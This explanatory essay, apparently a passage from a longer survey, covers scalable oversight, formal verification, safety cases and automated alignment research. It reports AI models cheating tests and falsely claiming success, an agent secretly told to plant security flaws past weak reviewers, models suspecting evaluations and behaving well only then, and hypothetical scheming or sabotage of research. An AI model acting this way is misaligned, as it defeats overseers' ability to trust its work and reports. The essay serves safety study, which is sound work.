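Under their main theorem, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking in some state, the human doesn't lose by it. This requires two assumptions. The game must be a Markov potential game, in which one shared function tracks how much either player gains or loses by changing their own behaviour. The human must also get no benefit, beyond what that function captures, when the agent asks instead of acting. The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the two players the same reward, but then the theorem only restates the premise that their interests agree.

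With a shared reward, the designers need a list of unsafe actions for every state. The reward includes a large penalty for any listed action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if the players can avoid every listed action, they can do so with the least possible oversight, and neither player alone can reduce the oversight further without giving up safety.

The same game also has a dangerous stable outcome, in which the human never oversees and the agent never asks. It is stable because asking only makes the agent worse off if the human never oversees, and the human gains nothing by overseeing if the agent never asks. Neither player can then prevent an unsafe action alone, however large the penalty. The theorem shows that a safe arrangement exists, but not that the players will find it.

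The researchers did find it in a small simulation. An agent had learned efficient routes across a grid before they added lava to those routes. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The human therefore needed to recognise danger but not to know the best action. However, the agent and the human learned to cooperate partly by stepping in lava, and equivalent mistakes would be unacceptable in a chemical plant.

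### Tightening the limit after each loss

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the same researchers use a panel of weak overseers to restrain a stronger agent. Each overseer scores the agent's candidate actions and a default action, such as making no change. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

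usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious it must be. After each action, someone records a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and λ changes by η(ℓ − α). Here α is the target loss rate and η controls the size of the adjustment. Losses above the target make the agent more cautious, and safe steps make it less so.

Above some level λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the agent always chooses the default. If the default never causes a loss, λ can't rise above λ̄ + η. Every loss pushes λ up, so this ceiling limits the number of losses. Over t steps, starting from λ₀,

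average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/t.

If λ₀ is 0, λ̄ is 1 and η is 0.1, the last term is 11/t, or about one percentage point after 1,000 steps. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, unlike the guarantees of standard conformal techniques.

It does need a default action that is harmless in every situation, at least one overseer who scores every other action differently from the default, and someone to observe the harm after each action. Poor overseers can raise λ̄, which makes the agent take longer to settle and fall back on the default more often, but the long-run limit stays the same. The overseers' skill therefore mostly affects how useful the agent is, while safety depends on the default and on whoever records the harm. If inspectors miss half the harm, the recorded rate can stay at 5% while the true rate is 10%.

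The researchers tested this on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed the code, each with access to only four other files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default (least thorough) | 0% | 12.0% |
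| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but at the strict ones it solved few problems that the default wouldn't have solved. It also relied on perfect information about losses, because the researchers knew which solutions contained a planted flaw. A company would have to find the flaws itself, which the weak overseers couldn't do reliably.

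The agent becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong. With a target of zero, the bound in the numerical example still allows 11 complete losses. That many may be acceptable if the losses are software bugs but not if they are explosions, and the researchers say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### A proof that nobody could review

Mathematics has a much stronger example of people safely relying on work they couldn't check themselves. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need 16 years to finish it and would probably miss mistakes.

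The proof is written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from fixed rules, regardless of why the author took it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof. People then have to understand only those lines, not the proof or the system that found it.

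The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its mathematics library, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists many of the checks. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it didn't depend on any extra assumptions. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes.

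Proof checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try without explicit instructions.

Using several checkers helps, but Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can fail on the same input. Breitner therefore built a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. This checker also accepted the Riemann proof.

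A program checks every step of the proof, whereas a person still has to judge the final step of a debate. Confidence in the result therefore doesn't depend on how good any reviewer is at number theory. This comes close to an absolute guarantee, but only for the exact statement that the program checked.

### What the formal statement means

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It fails because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

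That mistake would be discovered, because the statement has no proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose engineers want a proof that a drain valve never opens on a hot tank, but they define "hot" as above 1,000 °C and the tank never gets above 200 °C. The proof will succeed even if the valve is open all day.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its formal statement is part of Lean's mathematics library, where experts have vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

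Other statements are much harder to check. Xena describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

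Safety requirements usually start out in ordinary language, which makes the problem worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on formally checking AI agents' plans, finds that automatic translations into formal language usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance.

### From theorems to chemical plants

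Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. Their programme, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model mathematically describes the consequences of the system's actions. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails.

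For the chemical plant, the specification might be that pressure in the tank never exceeds ten bar. The world model would contain the equations that relate pressure to temperature, contents and valve positions. The verifier would have to show that no action the agent takes can push the pressure above the limit. A person could then rely on the result even if they could never control the plant as fast as the agent does.

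The proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε on each step, a plan that is safe in the model stays safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Small errors therefore build up over a long run, just as a fallible mentor's do. Safety now depends on the world model's accuracy instead of the mentor's, and the verifier can't improve that accuracy.

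Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the possible objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough by pointing out that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, if the verifier shows that the plant stays safe whatever buttons the operator presses, the model doesn't have to predict what the operator will do. They also argue that an AI system that can carry out a complicated, dangerous plan must be able to predict the world accurately, so a good enough model must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because such a system needs to understand only one route to disaster, whereas the world model has to cover all of them in a form that people can audit.

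Even a perfect model of physics would leave out facts that matter. Whether a molecule is poisonous depends on the details of human cells, which someone has to learn from data. Yu (2026) also warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a world model is safe to use, because errors can enter through faulty sensors, memory or execution.

Since 2024, proofs have become far easier to produce, as the Riemann hypothesis shows, but progress on trustworthy world models has been slower. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model together with a simpler version that a verifier can analyse, and points to methods that measure the error between the two. It presents this as a goal for the next generation of agents.

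According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the only approach already in practical use is runtime monitoring, which checks actions as they happen and gives guarantees for one or a few steps ahead. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably produce a safe result.

Monitoring can also cover gaps in the world model. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking during the journey whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, perhaps because the car reaches a kind of road the model doesn't include, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules. Safety then depends again on a default action, and on noticing in time that the assumptions have failed.

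### Estimating the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubt that anyone can write a formal definition of right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another system's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a chosen limit.

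If the limit on each action's chance of causing harm is one in a million and the estimates are right, 10,000 approved actions together have at most a 1% chance of causing harm. The guardrail's estimates might well use information the overseer lacks. They could reflect chemistry papers showing that a residue in the tank ignites when hot, even if the plant's operators had never heard of it. If the guardrail's data didn't settle whether the residue was dangerous, a properly cautious estimate of the risk would stay high, so the guardrail would keep the valve shut.

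People would still have to decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, but the Scientist AI would have to recognise each danger. The guarantee would therefore depend on its honesty and on the accuracy of its estimates. Bengio and colleagues argue that its training has a single best solution and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. But their paper is a research plan, and its argument contains no equations. Testing a one-in-a-million estimate against experience would take millions of comparable cases.

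### Whether slow review can replace missing competence

The main objection to all these schemes is that writing the specification or world model takes the competence the overseer lacked. Operators who don't know that a hot tank can explode when drained won't write a rule against draining it.

The best reply is that people have more time to work on a specification than to judge a single request. An operator may have seconds to judge an agent's request, but a panel could spend a year on a ten-page set of rules, consult chemists from other plants and apply the result to every later action. Dalrymple and colleagues add that AI systems could suggest specifications, criticise them and look for cases where two versions disagree. A reviewer would then only have to decide whether the valve should open in a particular case.

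Engineering partly supports this reply. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. An ordinary engineer can now build a safer bridge than the best engineers of the 1870s could, because the design rules contain what other people have learned. But bridge builders had many collapses to learn from, and AI developers can't learn about irreversible catastrophes in the same way.

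Reusing a specification also means reusing its mistakes. An omission from the rules affects every batch of chemicals, not just one as an operator's slip would. Extra reviewers won't catch the omission if none of them knows about the danger. An agent that tries to maximise output within the rules may also seek out the omission, so Dalrymple and colleagues warn that specifications for capable systems may have to be very accurate.

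Slow review is therefore most convincing when experts already understand the danger and can describe it briefly. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is far harder to formalise, because the harm depends on many facts about the person who follows the advice. For a reaction nobody has studied, the reviewers could forbid temperatures outside the range already tested. They wouldn't need to know what happens beyond that range, but they would need to be sure the plant can always stay within it.

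## Assessing AI systems that help judge their successors

Slow review helps only if the reviewers can rely on their evidence, and AI systems now produce much of that evidence at the leading AI companies. According to figures collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development. That means Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, which a person can do without understanding the work.

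### Who oversees what

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusions about misalignment with eight main claims, for instance that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Several overseers with different jobs therefore contribute to the final judgement.

| Point in the process | Overseer | What the overseer must get right |
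|---|---|---|
| Searching records of a model's behaviour | Mostly AI models | Recognising dangerous behaviour |
| Experiments on the new model | The people who direct and accept the work | Whether a result means what it seems to mean |
| The overall assessment | Company staff, with AI help | How strongly all the evidence together supports release |
| Outside review | Independent evaluators | Whether the argument holds, given what the company shares |

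The first of these jobs has already gone wrong once. In July 2026, Anthropic searched for security tests in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an AI agent picked out about 141,000 transcripts but missed others that should have been included. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group, and the missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first pass had flagged and found no further cases as serious as the four. Someone reading one transcript a minute would need more than 70 working years to check those 9.2 million, so the conclusion depends on Claude's ability to recognise the danger.

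Outside reviewers depend on the information they are given. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR's reviewers also had extensive private data for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

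### How honest research can give the wrong answer

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), examines what happens if this arrangement continues. In the plan it considers, Agent N and human researchers study Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, Agent N+1 goes into use and helps to judge Agent N+2. Like the amplification induction, the plan depends on a safe start and on every later step being sound.

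Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with assessments that look convincing but are wrong. They assume that no agent sabotages the research. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe, because the developers would then know they had failed.

Some research tasks are hard to supervise. Experts can agree on whether a mathematical proof is correct, or whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they can't state the rule they use to recognise the bus. But suppose researchers train a small model to deceive, find a method that exposes it, and ask whether the method would also expose Agent N+1, the successor they are assessing. No clear standard settles that question, and people's judgement on such questions is systematically flawed. The researchers can't put a possibly dangerous agent in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to measure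 something else, such as honesty in a test, and then judge how well that predicts what the agent would do.

Human scientists make such misjudgements too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Scientists usually correct these mistakes because someone tries again, but a developer who mistakenly releases a misaligned system may not get another try.

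Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones. An agent trained to produce work that people approve of learns to avoid the mistakes they notice, which leaves the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

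Current errors are often easy to catch. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both are earlier models. A broken program is also much easier to detect than a wrong judgement about what an experiment shows.

### Ten papers with one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

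For example, suppose 10% of agents scheme, and ten papers each report a test that an honest agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a schemer has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten, and an agent that passes them all has about a 1 in 9,200 chance of being a schemer.

If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a schemer would pass every test in that case, the chance that the agent is a schemer rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in 90. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely change this estimate, but one paper that tested the theory itself could change it more.

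The papers may also share unnoticed assumptions because the same model wrote them or the same people reviewed them. Bowkis and colleagues add that the links between the papers can change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that ruled this out fails at once.

They doubt that existing oversight procedures can handle such links. Prover-estimator debate allows for linked subclaims, but its bound on the computing power needed grows too fast for a safety assessment that depends on hundreds of results. Dividing the results into small groups would require less computing power, but could hide an assumption that several groups share.

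### The case for automating the research anyway

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful. He warns that AI could speed up the development of more capable systems while safety work is still limited by a small number of slow human researchers. He proposes aiming for an AI system that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building such a system should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence on their own, they could also build this system first and then use its help.

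He uses the same reasoning to respond to worries about supervision. Anyone who thinks people could solve the alignment problem by themselves must also think people can recognise good human alignment research. The AIs doing the research don't have to be superintelligent, so people would be judging work at a level they already know.

Carlsmith sees a weakness in this reply. When people judge a colleague's work, they rely partly on knowing how the colleague works and that he or she is trying to get it right. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the work itself. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

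He therefore wants to begin with research that experiments or formal proofs can check. He thinks much of this is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test methods for overseeing AI, study how training generalises and look for ways to detect scheming. Their results would make it safer to automate conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it. Companies also have a commercial reason to solve many of these problems, because they want to automate other work that is hard to evaluate.

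The disagreement is about how much judgement remains in the work that looks checkable. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an automated search for bad behaviour involves choices about what to look for and how to read the results. Carlsmith's argument is persuasive for a single experiment that someone can repeat, but weaker for the final step of using many experiments to reach a decision about a more capable system, because nobody can repeat that step safely.

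Researchers could measure part of this. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, so that researchers know the right conclusion. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of hidden errors that the second team misses would be direct evidence of how well the reviewers catch errors, but only for the kinds of error that the first team thinks of.

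### A safety case that rests on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to trust an AI research agent trained by debate. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The argument needs four claims:

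1. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can.
2. When they play that well, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because the developer keeps training the agent on debates about its new work.
4. An agent that is wrong so rarely can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if a model avoids trying a winning strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

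The overseer's competence matters most in the second claim, because the agent would learn wrong answers from judges who make systematic mistakes. In most debates the judge would be a model that simulates people, so the developer has to show both that the people judge well and that the model represents them faithfully. Trial debates in mathematics can give some evidence, but people who judge mathematical steps well may not judge a research plan well. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case. One of their ideas is to let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased.

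The fourth claim depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotaging a paper requires five bad actions. If the bad actions occur at random, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 80% of runs and took five bad actions in each of the others would have the same average error rate and sabotage 20% of its papers. It could pick those runs at random, so resetting it wouldn't prevent this. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run as well as a low average.

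The safety case covers only low-stakes settings, where a few errors do little damage. Research papers are low-stakes as long as no single paper decides whether the next system is released. Buhl and colleagues propose an extra check: a version of the model debates each paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. They warn that a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading might still pass.

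They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't meet the low-stakes condition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for mostly trying to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in other industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

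### Checking that people still understand the work

All these plans assume that the people who approve the research understand it, but that is becoming doubtful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, from October 2026, quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper proposes directly testing whether the people who approve the research understand it.

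Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the team. They would then question the team for up to about 90 minutes, soon enough after telling them that nobody would have time to make up for a lack of understanding. Team members could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. Each important part of the work would need at least one team member who could explain it.

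Each audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team has to stop developing that work, and the company has to hold back any release that depends on it, until the team fixes the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

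Passing an audit shows that people know what they built and why, which is a minimum requirement for meaningful approval, but it doesn't show that they are right. A team could explain all ten papers in the earlier example perfectly and still believe the mistaken theory. The auditors also don't expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry understands, and a hidden danger may well lie among the causes it doesn't understand. The audits would be more useful for this purpose if auditors also examined the overall safety assessment and asked which assumptions its pieces of evidence share.

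### Ten generations

Small differences between reviewers add up when each generation of AI helps judge the next. Suppose developers build one candidate in each of ten generations, and 10% of candidates are unsafe. The panel of three reviewers in the earlier example missed 0.8% of unsafe cases if their errors were independent and 10.1% if they shared a blind spot.

| Unsafe candidates the reviewers miss | Chance of approving an unsafe one in a given generation | Chance of approving at least one in ten generations |
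|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.08% | About 0.8% |
| 10.1% | About 1% | About 10% |
| 0.8% at first, doubling each time until they miss everything | From 0.08% to 10% | About 34% |

In the second row, the chance per generation is 0.1 × 0.101, or 0.0101. The chance over ten generations is 1 − (1 − 0.0101)¹⁰, or 9.7%. If developers replaced each rejected candidate until the reviewers approved one, the ten-generation chance would rise to 10.6%.

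The first two rows assume that the share of unsafe candidates and the miss rate stay constant, and that the outcome in one generation doesn't affect the next. None of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly. More capable candidates may be harder to judge, as in the third row. An unsafe system that gets through would also help to judge its successor. That doesn't change the chance of a first wrong approval, but it makes a second one more likely. The miss rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for reviewers of advanced AI.

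Better training would help as much as better review. If just 1% of candidates were unsafe, reviewers with the blind spot would have about a 1% chance of approving an unsafe one over ten generations.

To estimate either number, developers have to test models and assume they behave the same way in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, one model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This weakens the assumption. If an unsafe candidate behaves well whenever it suspects a test, every reviewer sees the same good behaviour, so adding reviewers doesn't help.
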